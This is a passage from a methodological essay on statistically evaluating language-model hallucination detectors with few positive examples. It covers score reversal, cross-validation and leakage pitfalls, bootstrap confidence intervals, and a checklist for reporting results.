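The pooled score of a useless detector has a standard deviation of 0.024. Before the reversal, semantic entropy was only about one standard deviation below chance, and the judging model was less than half of one below. Retrieval-augmented verification was almost two standard deviations above chance, so reversing it made its pooled result worse. If the rule was to reverse detectors with an average below 0.5, the NLI detector should also have been reversed.

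The evidence for reversing the retrieval-augmented verification score is stronger within individual datasets. Before the reversal, its AUROC was 0.39 on *Natural Questions*, 2.3 standard deviations below chance, and 0.38 on *TruthfulQA*. The pooled AUROC favors the original direction because most of its pairs compare answers from different datasets. On those pairs the reversed score has an AUROC of about 0.43, so neither direction scores above chance on both within-dataset and cross-dataset pairs.

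Reversing a score for every model also hurts the results for models on which its original direction was correct. On Qwen2.5-3B's answers to *TruthfulQA*, semantic entropy fell from 0.693 before the reversal to 0.307 after it, the worst result in the benchmark. On the same model's answers to *Natural Questions*, it fell from 0.615 to 0.385. The *TruthfulQA* result rests on only two correct answers, so it is weak evidence about which direction is right, but it shows how much the choice can change a ranking.

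Reversing any score with an AUROC of 0.30 gives 0.70, whether the original result was a real effect or luck, so the improvement on ARC-Challenge from 0.30 to 0.70 doesn't confirm the "genuine detection capability" that Cherif infers from it. The correction also reverses the ranking of items, and it changes the calibration unless the scores happen to be symmetric, although Cherif writes that it affects neither.

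The paper recommends that users of small models reverse all three detectors, but in its limitations section it advises checking the direction on labelled validation data first. Checking first is much safer, because users who skip this step could reverse a detector that works.

### Choosing the direction on separate data

The definitions of many detectors establish, before any test, whether high or low scores should indicate hallucination. High perplexity and high semantic entropy are supposed to indicate it, so an AUROC of 0.30 for either measure is a bad result. Reporting 0.30 instead of reversing the scores to get 0.70 lets readers combine the result with other tests and see whether the reversal persists.

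For some detectors, training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "hallucination". For example, contrast-consistent search (CCS), one of the detectors that Li and colleagues test in *OpenHalDet*, trains a probe without labels. The probe learns to give two contrasting versions of each item probabilities p₀ and p₁ that are confident and add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 meets these conditions just as well as one that gives 0.1 and 0.9.

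Li and colleagues use labels from the training data to choose the score's orientation. They compute (p₀ + 1 − p₁)/2 for the training items, check whether it needs reversing to match the hallucination labels, and use the same orientation for the test items. HaloScope, another detector in the benchmark, measures the size of a hidden state after projecting it onto a few main directions of variation. Li and colleagues try up to 15 such directions and both orientations of the score, and keep the combination with the highest AUROC on the training labels. HaloScope's final classifier then learns from labels built with that score.

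Choosing a detector's direction on the training items avoids the bias from choosing it on the test set. If the detector is useless, the direction that worked better in training has no advantage on new items, so the average test AUROC is 0.50 instead of 0.60. However, the researcher will sometimes choose the wrong direction for a useful detector. With plenty of negatives and the exponential assumption, choosing correctly 95% of the time takes about 25 positives if the true AUROC is 0.6, and about six if it is 0.7. A validation set with five hallucinations is therefore too small to reliably choose the direction of a weak detector.

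This rule can't explain why the printed *OpenHalDet* results include no AUROC below 50%. For the model Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues list 289 AUROCs, covering 17 detector variants on 17 datasets. Twenty-four lie between 50% and 52%, but none lies below 50%, and the tables for the other models show the same pattern. If the directions came only from definitions and training data, roughly as many results should fall just below 50% as just above it.

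The pattern is clearest for CCS, where five of the 17 results for Qwen3-8B are between 50% and 52%. A probe that weak should score below 50% about half the time, even if its direction was chosen on training labels. Reporting the larger of A and 1 − A on the test set would produce this pattern, although the printed numbers alone don't prove that this happened. If it did, readers can't use the tables to check whether semantic entropy is also reversed for Llama-3.2-3B, a model about as large as the biggest one Cherif tested.

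The effect would be largest on the benchmark's small test sets. Judging by the Qwen3-8B scores, the two classes in *HumanEval* contain 11 and 22 items. With classes that small, a useless detector's score would have a standard deviation of 0.108, and 95% of such scores would fall between 0.29 and 0.71. Of the 17 detector variants, 14 fall inside that range. Their average is 0.63, while useless detectors would average 0.59 if the researcher chose each detector's direction on the test set.

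*HotpotQA* seems to have even fewer items for this model. All 17 scores fit multiples of 1/128, and 15 of them also fit multiples of 1/64. The product of the two class sizes is therefore probably either 128, or 64 with ties between items producing the half steps. In either case, the rarer class has at most eight items. On such a test set, useless detectors would average at least 60% after reversal, and the 17 variants average 65%.

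The highest scores on that test set are also very uncertain. Self-evaluation has an AUROC of 96.9%, the best of all 289 results. Even with eight items in each class, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a logit interval from 60% to 100%. CCS scores 82.8% on the same test set, although its average for Qwen3-8B is 60%.

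## How splitting the data changes the result

Detectors such as perplexity need no training, so researchers can score every labelled item with them. A probe learns from labelled items, so researchers have to test it on items it wasn't trained on. With little data, they usually use cross-validation. They divide the items into, say, five folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. When positives are scarce, the way they divide the items and combine the results from the folds can change the AUROC by 0.1 or more.

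### Folds with one positive or none

Suppose 5 of 200 items are hallucinations and a random split puts 40 items in each of five folds. The chance that every fold gets exactly one hallucination is

40⁵ / "200 choose 5" = 0.04.

In 96% of splits, at least one of the five folds has no hallucinations, so AUROC is undefined on that fold. On average, 1.6 folds have none. Such folds quickly become rarer as the number of hallucinations in the data increases.

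| Positives among 200 items | Random splits with at least one empty fold |
|---|---|
| 5 | 96% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 20 | 4% |

Skipping the folds with no hallucinations and averaging the rest gives some hallucinations much more weight than others. If the folds contain 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 hallucinations, each hallucination that is alone in its fold counts for a third of the average, while each of the three that share a fold counts for a ninth.

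Stratified splitting avoids folds with no hallucinations by dividing each class separately, so every fold gets one hallucination and 39 correct answers. But a fold's AUROC is then just the share of its correct answers that the one hallucination outscores. Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.8, its scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, and each fold has many correct answers. A hallucination then ranks below the median correct answer 11.7% of the time, which gives its fold an AUROC below 0.5. The chance of this happening in at least one of five folds is 1 − 0.883⁵, or 46%.

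| True AUROC | Runs with at least one of five folds below 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 89% |
| 0.7 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 16% |

Other score distributions can make folds with an AUROC below 0.5 even more common. At a true AUROC of 0.8, the chance of at least one such fold is 58% for the exponential scores behind the Hanley–McNeil formula and 67% for the all-or-nothing detector. So with one positive per fold, a single fold below 0.5 is very weak evidence of a reversed score or wrong labels.

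In the test by Pawar and colleagues on 30 sets of questions about long documents, the GPT-5.1 results seem to include five items of one class and 25 of the other, since the 13 AUROCs they report after combining all folds are multiples of 1/125. Each of their five stratified folds would then hold one item of the rarer class and five of the other, so without ties a fold's AUROC could only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

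Researchers often repeat cross-validation with new random folds and average the results. This averages out the effect of which items share a fold, but every repeat uses the same five hallucinations. For a fixed detector with a true AUROC of 0.8 and normally distributed scores, a single fold's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the average over five folds has a standard error of 0.10. Treating the 500 fold results from a hundred repeats as independent would give a standard error of 0.22/√500, or 0.01, which is ten times too small.

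### How leave-one-out testing can give an AUROC of 0

In leave-one-out testing, each fold is a single item and the model trains on all the others. This leaves as many positives as possible for training, which helps when there are only five. But removing a positive changes the class balance of the training data differently from removing a negative.

The effect is easiest to see with 200 items, 5 of them hallucinations, and a model that ignores its input and always predicts the share of hallucinations in its training data. A held-out hallucination gets a score of 4/199, because only 4 hallucinations remain in the training data, while a held-out correct answer gets 5/199. Every hallucination therefore scores lower than every correct answer, and the AUROC is 0. If a researcher then reversed the scores, the AUROC would be 1, and the model would be reported as a perfect detector.

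A model that does use its input has a milder version of the same problem. Logistic regression, for instance, adds a constant to every score that reflects the class balance in training. On the log-odds scale, the constant for a held-out hallucination is lower than the one for a held-out correct answer by

ln(5/194) − ln(4/195) = 0.23.

The next table shows how this changes the AUROC of a well-calibrated model with normally distributed scores of equal spread, assuming that leaving out an item changes nothing else about the model.

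| True AUROC | Leave-one-out, 5 positives in 200 | Leave-one-out, 20 positives in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

This shift alone can push a weak but useful detector below chance. It matters most for weak detectors because their log-odds vary little, so a constant of 0.23 is large by comparison. In a real probe, the weights also change with each omission, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

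Giving the two classes equal total weight in training removes this shift, because the constant no longer depends on how many positives there are. Another solution is to leave out one positive and one negative together, train on the other 198 items, and check which of the two scores higher. The useless model then gives both items the same score, 4/198, and these ties give it the correct AUROC of 0.5. With 5 positives and 195 negatives, this requires training 975 models, which is practical for a small probe but not for a large one.

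### Averaging the folds or pooling the scores

Researchers can compute an AUROC for each fold and average the results, or pool the scores from all folds and compute a single AUROC. With five stratified folds, averaging uses only the positive-negative pairs within each fold, which are 5 × 39 = 195 of the 975 possible pairs, while pooling uses all 975.

For a detector that needs no training, the choice between averaging and pooling makes little difference on average. With normally distributed scores and a true AUROC of 0.8, the standard error is 0.100 for averaging and 0.099 for pooling. Averaging loses little precision because the limiting factor is the five hallucinations, not the number of pairs.

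For a trained detector, four fifths of the pooled pairs compare scores from two different models. A score of 0.4 from one model may indicate more risk than 0.5 from another, so a pair can count as wrongly ordered even if both models rank their own items perfectly. This effect can be large, as it is for the useless model from the leave-one-out example. With random, unstratified folds, the more hallucinations a fold contains, the fewer remain for training and the lower that fold's scores are. With 5 positives among 200 items, the model's pooled AUROC averages 0.28 over all possible splits. Every item within a fold gets the same score, so averaging AUROC over the folds where it is defined gives 0.5. Stratified folds give 0.5 whether AUROC is pooled or averaged.

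Pawar and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 suggest that stratification doesn't remove the other differences between the models. The table shows four methods on *SQuAD*, a set of reading-comprehension questions. CoCoA SP multiplies an answer's negative log-probability by its average difference in meaning from the other sampled answers. Gated Hybrid uses a version of semantic entropy when the sampled answers disagree and a trained classifier when they all mean the same thing. Stacked Hybrid is one of the three stacked classifiers, which learn from both token probabilities and semantic disagreement.

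| Method | Trained | Average of five folds | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | No | 0.745 | 0.736 |
| CoCoA SP | No | 0.621 | 0.623 |
| Gated Hybrid | Yes | 0.655 | 0.605 |
| Stacked Hybrid | Yes | 0.678 | 0.588 |

Stacked Hybrid's AUROC is 0.057 higher than CoCoA SP's when the folds are averaged, but 0.035 lower when the scores are pooled. About a fifth of the pooled pairs lie within a fold, so Stacked Hybrid's AUROC on pairs that span two folds must be about 0.57.

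GPT-5.4's results on the other large text datasets show the same pattern. Over five datasets, pooling lowered all 15 results for the stacked classifiers, by 0.030 on average. The 15 results for TopK and the two CoCoA scores, which need no training, hardly changed on average; nine rose and six fell. Differences between the trained models are the most likely explanation for the drop, although the *SQuAD* results account for more than half of its total.

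For GPT-4.1-mini on the 30 long-document question sets, Gated Hybrid ranks first under averaging (0.731, against 0.683 for CoCoA SP), but CoCoA SP ranks first under pooling (0.728, against 0.688 for Gated Hybrid). Neither class was scarce there, since the pooled values are consistent with 14 items of one class and 16 of the other.

CoCoA SP has no training step, so each answer has the same score in both calculations. Its AUROC still changes by 0.045, because averaging uses only about 45 of the 224 pairs. The pooled bootstrap intervals, 0.53 to 0.92 for CoCoA SP and 0.47 to 0.88 for Gated Hybrid, are so wide that neither ranking is reliable.

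The change can be larger when one class is scarcer. GPT-5.4's pooled results on the same task are consistent with seven items in one class and 21 in the other. TopK, which needs no training, ranks third of the 13 methods by average fold AUROC (0.685) but eleventh by pooled AUROC (0.585). The fold average uses only about 29 of the 147 pairs of items from opposite classes, because the other pairs span two folds.

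An untrained detector doesn't need folds, and a single AUROC on all the items uses every available pair of positive and negative examples. For a trained detector, I think averaging the AUROCs from each fold is fairer than pooling the scores, because a user will run one model and compare its scores only with each other. The average still depends on which items share a fold, so the split is worth repeating many times, as long as the repeats aren't counted as new data.

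### Shared questions in the training and test data

Many detector datasets contain several answers to each question. If researchers split the answers at random, most questions end up in both the training and the test data. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) measured how much this overlap inflates the results.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B generated ten answers to each question in four question-answering datasets. Three detectors were then trained on hidden states. HARP projects the final layer's states onto 256 directions and uses the highest token score. ACT-ViT applies a small transformer to activations from many layers and tokens. LOTUS, the paper's own method, compresses summaries of nine layers into 896 numbers per answer and trains a random forest on them.

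Each detector went through two kinds of split, with the same answers, labels and training procedure. The question-level split puts 75% of the eligible questions in training and keeps all ten answers to a question together. The answer-level split assigns 75% of the individual answers to training. A question then appears on both sides with probability

1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ = 0.94,

and the observed overlap was 92.6% to 95.7%. The answer-level split gave a higher AUROC for every detector, model and dataset.

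| Detector | Smallest gain in AUROC | Average gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| LOTUS | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The largest gain was for HARP on Qwen's answers to *NQ-Open*, a set of real search queries, where its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.81. HARP's published AUROC for this model and dataset is 0.84, and its released code splits by answer. With that split, Sharma and colleagues came fairly close to HARP's published results for Qwen on answers they generated themselves. Their results for LLaMA were on average 0.03 lower than the published ones, and they couldn't identify why.

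The split can also change which detector looks better, because detectors benefit by different amounts. On Qwen's answers to *TyDiQA-GP*, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, ACT-ViT scores higher than HARP with the question-level split (0.83 vs. 0.80) but lower with the answer-level split (0.87 vs. 0.92).

A detector can exploit shared questions by learning which ones the model tends to get wrong. The way questions were selected may make this easier here. Only questions that the model answered correctly at least once were eligible for training, and all answers to the remaining questions went into the test set. If the answer-level split also followed this rule, as the nearly identical test sizes suggest, almost every question seen in training had at least one correct answer, while the unseen questions had almost nothing but hallucinations. Recognising a question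 from training would then be a good way to spot correct answers. The gains might be smaller in a dataset whose questions were not selected this way.

Even when the data is split by question, a detector can score well by recognising difficult questions. To measure this effect, Sharma and colleagues computed a within-question AUROC, which compares each hallucinated answer only with correct answers to the same question. A detector that gives all ten answers to a question the same score gets 0.5, however good its ordinary AUROC is. The table gives both measures for Qwen, using question-level splits.

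| Detector | *TruthfulQA*, all pairs | *TruthfulQA*, within questions | *TyDiQA-GP*, all pairs | *TyDiQA-GP*, within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| LOTUS | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On *TruthfulQA*, some of each detector's performance seems to come from identifying difficult questions, and HARP depends on this most. On *TyDiQA-GP*, the two measures nearly agree. The within-question figures are less precise because they use only questions with both correct and hallucinated answers. The *TyDiQA-GP* test sets for Qwen had about 940 to 1,040 pairs, but these may come from few questions. Ten answers to one question can form at most 25 pairs, so 940 pairs could come from as few as 38 questions.

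When positives are scarce, splitting by question can leave some folds with none. If five hallucinated answers come from only two questions, at most two folds in five-fold cross-validation can contain any. Splitting by answer could spread them over all five folds, but it would test the detector on questions that were also in its training data.

### Spread between runs

Sharma and colleagues ran each comparison with five different random splits and reported the standard deviation. For LOTUS with Qwen, this was 0.001 on *TriviaQA* but 0.052 on *NQ-Open*. Qwen got few *NQ-Open* questions right, so correct answers were the scarce class, with about 280 in the test set.

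If those 280 answers were independent and their scores were exponentially distributed, the standard error would be about 0.016. The observed spread of 0.052 is what about 26 independent answers would give. Clustering probably explains part of the difference, because several correct answers can come from the same question, and differences between the five trained models explain some of the rest. LOTUS's average lead over ACT-ViT in this test is 0.002, so the test can't show which is better.

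The standard deviation over five runs is a rough estimate. If the results were normally distributed and independent, a measured value of 0.052 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.03 to 0.15. But the results aren't independent, because all five runs draw on the same questions. Two random training sets that each contain 75% of the questions share about three quarters of their questions, so the spread between runs tends to understate how much results would vary with entirely new data.

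Leakage can also make results look more stable. LOTUS's standard deviation on *NQ-Open* fell from 0.052 to 0.010 with the answer-level split, and that split gave a smaller standard deviation in 20 of the 24 combinations of detector, model and dataset. A reader could mistake this stability for reliability when it came from shared questions.

### What retraining adds to the uncertainty

Like the intervals in *PARALLAX*, those of Pawar and colleagues keep the trained detector fixed, so they leave out the variation from retraining it.

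On LLaMA's answers to *TruthfulQA*, HARP's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.054 over the five runs, compared with 0.013 for ACT-ViT and 0.014 for LOTUS. The test sets were about the same size, so chance differences in the test items should affect all three methods about equally. Most of HARP's extra spread probably comes from training, so resampling the test scores of one trained HARP model would miss it.

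The interval also doesn't reflect other choices made before testing. Pawar and colleagues tried 15 combinations of a similarity threshold and the strength of a penalty on large weights. The average AUROC of their stacked classifiers ranged from 0.755 to 0.777 on *SQuAD* but from 0.485 to 0.624 on the 30 long-document question sets. They also generated a new set of answers with GPT-4.1-mini. On summaries of financial texts, TopK had a pooled AUROC of 0.610 (interval 0.51 to 0.70) in the original run and 0.309 in the new one. The new run used a different, text-only configuration, so the drop may not be due to chance alone.

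Whether a confidence interval should include variation from retraining depends on the claim. Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, distinguish the performance of one trained model from the average performance of its training procedure over many possible training sets. For a company about to deploy one particular probe, an interval from a separate test set is appropriate because it describes the performance of that probe. If a paper recommends a type of probe to other people, the claim is about the training procedure, and the interval should include variation in training.

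With few test positives, retraining may add little to the total error. If the standard error from the test items is 0.10 and the standard deviation from retraining is 0.05, the combined value is √(0.10² + 0.05²), or 0.11. With 500 test positives, the standard error from the test items would be about 0.01 and the combined value about 0.05, so an interval that ignored retraining would be about five times too narrow.

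Some datasets have so few positives that researchers can't afford to set any aside for testing. Medical researchers have long had this problem and often use all their patients for both training and testing. A model usually performs better on its own training data than on new data, and statisticians call this bias optimism. The most common correction, due to Harrell, has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data and compute its AUROC on the same data.
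2. Draw a bootstrap sample, retrain the model on it, and subtract the retrained model's AUROC on the original data from its AUROC on the bootstrap sample.
3. Repeat the second step many times, average the differences, and subtract that average from the first AUROC.

Noma, Shinozaki and colleagues (2020) point out in *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models* that medical papers often correct the AUROC this way but not its confidence interval. They tested several intervals with a target coverage of 95% on simulated patients modelled on a heart-attack trial, using logistic regression with 8 or 17 predictors. The expected number of positives ranged from 1 to 40 per predictor, and the smallest setting had 8 expected positives among 64 patients. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of 56 scenarios.

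| Interval | How it works | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DeLong | Formula applied to the training data | Too low, especially with few positives per predictor |
| Plain bootstrap | Retrains on each redraw but doesn't correct for optimism | Lower still |
| Shifted bootstrap | Moves the plain bootstrap interval down by the estimated optimism | Near 95% from about 10 positives per predictor, clearly too low at 1 or 3 |
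| Two-stage bootstrap | Repeats the whole correction inside every redraw | Near 95%, except at 1 positive per predictor |

The plain bootstrap retrains the model on every redraw and still does worst, so retraining alone is not enough. The two-stage version works much better, but it requires retraining the model about a million times if each stage uses 1,000 redraws.

At one positive per predictor, the two-stage interval still had low coverage with Harrell's correction. It reached valid coverage with another correction, the 0.632+ method, which combines the AUROC on the training data with the average AUROC on items left out of each redraw:

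corrected AUROC = (1 − w) × training AUROC + w × left-out AUROC.

The weight w rises from 0.632 to 1 as overfitting gets worse. With five positives, though, a redraw leaves out only about 1.6 of them on average, so the AUROC on the left-out examples usually depends on one or two hallucinations.

Takano and colleagues show that the shifted and two-stage bootstraps reproduce the variation in the training procedure's average performance. They propose other intervals for the performance of the one model actually trained. The simpler version computes, for each redraw,

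A − (AUROC of the retrained model on the redraw − its AUROC on the original data),

where A is the original model's AUROC on its own training data. The middle 95% of these values form the interval. A more thorough version repeats the optimism correction inside each redraw, and in their simulations its coverage for AUROC was generally closer to 95% than that of either method from Noma and colleagues. The simpler version gave similar results with moderate or large numbers of positives per predictor, but its intervals could be narrower when there were few.

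Combining retraining with cross-validation can reintroduce leakage. If researchers redraw five positives with replacement, 96% of redraws contain at least one of them more than once. Dividing the redraw into folds can then put one copy in training and another in the test fold. This has the same effect as splitting the answers to one question across folds, so all copies of an example have to stay in the same fold.

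These simulations all had far more positives per predictor than a probe on hidden states has when it learns from a handful of hallucinations. LOTUS trains its classifier on 896 numbers per answer, so matching even the hardest setting that Noma and colleagues tried, one positive per predictor, would take 896 hallucinations. Five hallucinations would give about one for every 180 predictors. Penalties on large weights and similar techniques let such models learn anyway, but Noma and colleagues simulated logistic regression without any penalty, so their results don't show whether even the two-stage interval would be reliable for such a probe.

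## What a report should contain

To judge a detector test with few positives, readers need to know how many positives there were, where the detector ranked each one, and how many other results the researchers could have reported instead. The eight items below cover this, in roughly the order readers need them.

1. The number of positives and negatives behind every reported score, including the scores for each model, dataset and fold. The smaller class limits the precision of AUROC, and the total doesn't reveal its size.
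2. The number of independent clusters, such as questions or documents, that the positives come from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing cluster counts beside question counts. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for clusters tripled the standard error.
3. Who or what labelled the items, and how often a human check found errors in each class. When hallucinations are rare, correct answers with the wrong label can outnumber the real positives.
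4. Which end of the score counts as a sign of hallucination, and when the researchers decided this. Deciding after seeing the test labels makes useless detectors look better than chance.
5. AUROC with an interval, the exact method behind it and the sources of variation it includes. A conference checklist reproduced in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) requires authors to state these sources, such as the train/test split or the random starting point of training. It also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values.
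6. AP beside the prevalence, because an AP of 0.20 is excellent at a prevalence of 2% and no better than chance at 20%.
7. The result for every split, including those where AUROC is undefined. Averages over the remaining splits hide how many had no positives.
8. The number of detectors, layers, prompts and settings that the researchers tried, including those they dropped. The best of many results is usually partly luck.

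### One result, reported twice

Suppose a team tests a detector on 400 answers, eight of which are hallucinations. A paper would commonly report the result like this:

> Our detector achieves an AUROC of 0.844 on a test set of 400 answers, outperforming the strongest baseline (0.801).

A full version could read:

> We tested the detector on one answer to each of 400 questions. Eight (2.0%) were hallucinations and 392 were correct. A judging model flagged 11 answers; two annotators read all 11 and rejected three. They also read a random 100 of the other 389 answers and found no missed hallucinations. We decided before scoring any answers that high scores would indicate hallucination. The detector needs no training, and this was its only test set. The hallucinations ranked 2nd, 5th, 9th, 21st, 40th, 66th, 118th and 263rd, with no ties. AUROC was 0.84 (95% logit interval with DeLong's standard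 error: 0.63 to 0.95). Average precision was 0.22 (95% logit interval: 0.05 to 0.60), compared with an expected 0.03 for a random ranking. Both intervals treat the labels as fixed. An exact Mann–Whitney test against chance gave a one-sided p-value of 0.0002. The baseline's AUROC was 0.80. Our detector ranked five of the eight hallucinations higher than the baseline did and three lower (two-sided sign test, p = 0.73), so these data don't show which detector is better. We compared six versions of the detector on separate development data and ran only the chosen one on these 400 answers.

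The ranks of the eight positive examples are the most useful addition. With these and the total of 400 examples, a reader can recompute the AUROC, the AP and both intervals, or try another method of calculating the intervals. For example, the Hanley–McNeil standard error gives an AUROC interval of 0.60 to 0.95.

The labelling details matter because the intervals don't account for missed hallucinations. Finding no errors in 100 answers is compatible with as many as nine among the 389, more than the eight the team found. If nine were missed and the detector ranked them at random, its AUROC on all 17 hallucinations would be about 0.66.

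The team could also report that flagging the top 40 answers catches five of the eight hallucinations, a recall of 0.63. The sample size for that figure is the eight hallucinations, not all 400 answers. A Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that works well in small samples, runs from 0.31 to 0.86. A percentile bootstrap would be a poor choice here. In Anglin's simulations with a true recall of 0.95, its intervals covered the true value only 66% of the time with 20 positives and 38% with ten.

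### When there are too few positives for a metric

With one or two positives, their ranks are more informative than any summary statistic. If the only hallucination among 400 answers ranks 12th, the AUROC is 0.97, which looks outstanding. The exact one-sided p-value is 12/400, or 0.03, because a detector that ranked answers at random would put the hallucination in the top 12 3% of the time. Readers can calculate both figures from "the one hallucination ranked 12th of 400", which doesn't imply that anyone has measured the detector's AUROC to two decimals.

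With fewer than six positives, the exact paired test for comparing detectors can't reach the two-sided 5% level, whatever the scores. Authors should then state that the data don't support ranking the detectors, and they shouldn't print the highest AUROC in bold. Miller notes that bolding the best score without testing the difference is common in language model evaluation.

A test with no positives still puts an upper limit on the model's hallucination rate. If a model makes no errors in 50 answers, as three of Cherif's four models did on ARC-Challenge, the one-sided 95% limit is 5.8%. The test also shows how often the detector raises false alarms at a threshold chosen in advance, but it can't show whether the detector catches any hallucinations.

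### Ways to get more positives

Researchers can label more random outputs, label the outputs that a detector scores as most likely to be hallucinated, or write hallucinations themselves. These options affect the two metrics differently.

| Source of extra positives | AUROC | AP | Can weighting correct the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More random outputs | Same on average | Nearly the same on average | No correction needed |
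| More high-scoring outputs | Can move either way | Usually rises with prevalence | Yes, if every output had a known, non-zero chance of selection |
| Synthetic hallucinations | Moves towards the AUROC on synthetic items | Usually rises with prevalence | No |

Random labelling is the safest option, but it requires the most labelling. At a prevalence of 2% and a true AUROC of 0.8, an interval of about ±0.10 requires 27 positives. Going from eight positives to 27 would take roughly 950 more labelled answers.

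Labelling mostly high-scoring outputs finds positives much faster than labelling a random sample. Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs, 200 of them hallucinations. The 1,000 highest-scoring outputs contain 120 hallucinations and the other 9,000 contain 80, in random order within each group. The detector's true AUROC is then 0.76 and its AP is 0.09. A random sample of 400 outputs would contain about eight hallucinations. If the researchers instead label 300 of the top 1,000 and 100 of the rest, they can expect to find about 37.

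Without weights, this sample would give an AUROC of about 0.62 and an AP of about 0.13. AUROC falls because the sample leaves out most of the low-scoring correct answers, which are the easiest for hallucinations to outrank. AP rises because hallucinations now make up 9% of the sample.

Known sampling rates make it possible to correct both. Each labelled item gets a weight w equal to 1 divided by its chance of selection, so an item from the top group counts as 3.3 outputs and an item from the rest counts as 90. Then

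weighted AUROC = Σ wᵢwⱼ (over pairs where positive i outscores negative j) / (Σ wᵢ × Σ wⱼ),

with ties counting half. For AP, the precision at each rank becomes the total weight of the positives down to that rank divided by the total weight of all items down to it. The average over positives uses their weights too.

Weighting removes most of the bias, but it can leave AUROC less precise than a random sample would. In this example, the researchers can expect to find only 0.9 hallucinations among the 100 lower-scoring outputs, and each one has a weight of 90. The weighted AUROC would be about 0.96 if they found none, 0.74 if they found one and 0.66 if they found two. Its standard error is about 0.16 with 37 positives, compared with 0.11 for a random sample of the same size with only eight.

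The extra labels reduce the standard error of the precision in the top 1,000 from about 0.05 to 0.02, which may be what a team needs if it will review only the top flags. To measure AUROC better, researchers have to find hallucinations that the detector misses, for instance by labelling more answers to hard questions, again at known rates. If they label nothing below some score, weighting cannot correct for the hallucinations missed there. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when mainly patients who test positive get a definitive diagnosis.

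Synthetic hallucinations are cheap, since a second model can insert false names or dates into correct answers by the thousand. But they change what the test measures. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on eight real hallucinations and 0.95 on 92 synthetic ones, its combined AUROC is

(8 × 0.70 + 92 × 0.95) / 100 = 0.93.

The interval around 0.93 would be fairly narrow, but it would provide almost no information about how well the detector performs on real hallucinations. Weighting can't correct this, because the synthetic items were never among the model's outputs. Reporting results separately for real and synthetic items avoids the problem.

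### Reporting the best of many detectors

A researcher who tries many detectors and reports the highest AUROC is selecting partly for luck. The next table uses a normal approximation to show how large this effect is when every detector performs at chance and the test has eight positives among 400 items. The last column applies to detectors whose AUROCs are positively correlated, as they might be for probes on different layers of one model.

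| Detectors tried | Average best AUROC, independent | Average best AUROC, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The usual remedy is to choose a detector on one set of data and test only that detector on another. With eight positives, an even split leaves only four for choosing and four for testing. Rink and Brannath (2023), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, propose testing several promising candidates on the final test set and correcting the confidence bound to account for selecting among them.

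Their method starts with bootstrap tilting, which reweights the test items to imitate a population in which the chosen model performs worse. Tilting lowers that performance until a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. The performance at that point is the lower confidence bound.

To account for selection, the method scores every candidate on the same bootstrap resamples, without retraining, and converts each score to a percentile of that candidate's own results. The distribution of the highest percentile in each resample shows how well the top candidate tends to do by chance, and the method uses it to set a stricter cut-off than 5%. Because all candidates share the same resamples, the correction is smaller when their results are strongly correlated.

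These bounds had more reliable coverage than the other methods Rink and Brannath compared in 5,000 simulations per setting, while DeLong lower bounds for AUROC exceeded the true value too often. On a breast cancer dataset with 175 test items, the chosen model had an AUROC of 0.994 and a corrected lower bound of 0.983 or 0.984, depending on how many candidate models they tested. But the simulated classes were balanced, with 100 or 150 test items for AUROC, so the coverage with eight positives is unknown. Tilting only reweights the positives in the sample, so like any bootstrap it can't account for kinds of hallucination missing from the sample.

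A simpler correction, due to Šidák, works with any interval. For the best of K detectors, it replaces the error rate α with

1 − (1 − α)^(1/K).

The invented test gave an AUROC of 0.84 on 400 answers. The one-sided 95% lower limit, calculated with the same logit method, would be 0.67 if only one detector had been tested, 0.54 if this detector were the best of ten and 0.48 if it were the best of 32. The correction is often stricter than necessary because it ignores the correlation between detectors, but a reader can apply it to a published result in a minute if the paper gives K.

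To test whether the best detector beats chance, researchers can shuffle the labels many times, each time recomputing the AUROC of every detector they tried and recording the highest. Comparing the highest AUROC on the true labels with these maxima accounts for the number of detectors and the correlation between them.

### Existing guidance

General guidance on testing language models covers some of these items, but it is mostly about average scores such as accuracy. Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, along with the number of questions. A paper comparing two models should give the paired difference, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the models' scores. Miller's standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normal. Miller considers the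 bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approach fails on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for accuracy covered the true value only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also covered it less than 95% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, but agree with Miller that the central limit theorem works well for tests with thousands of questions. For AUROC, though, even a test with 1,000 answers can be small, because at a 2% hallucination rate it has only 20 positives.

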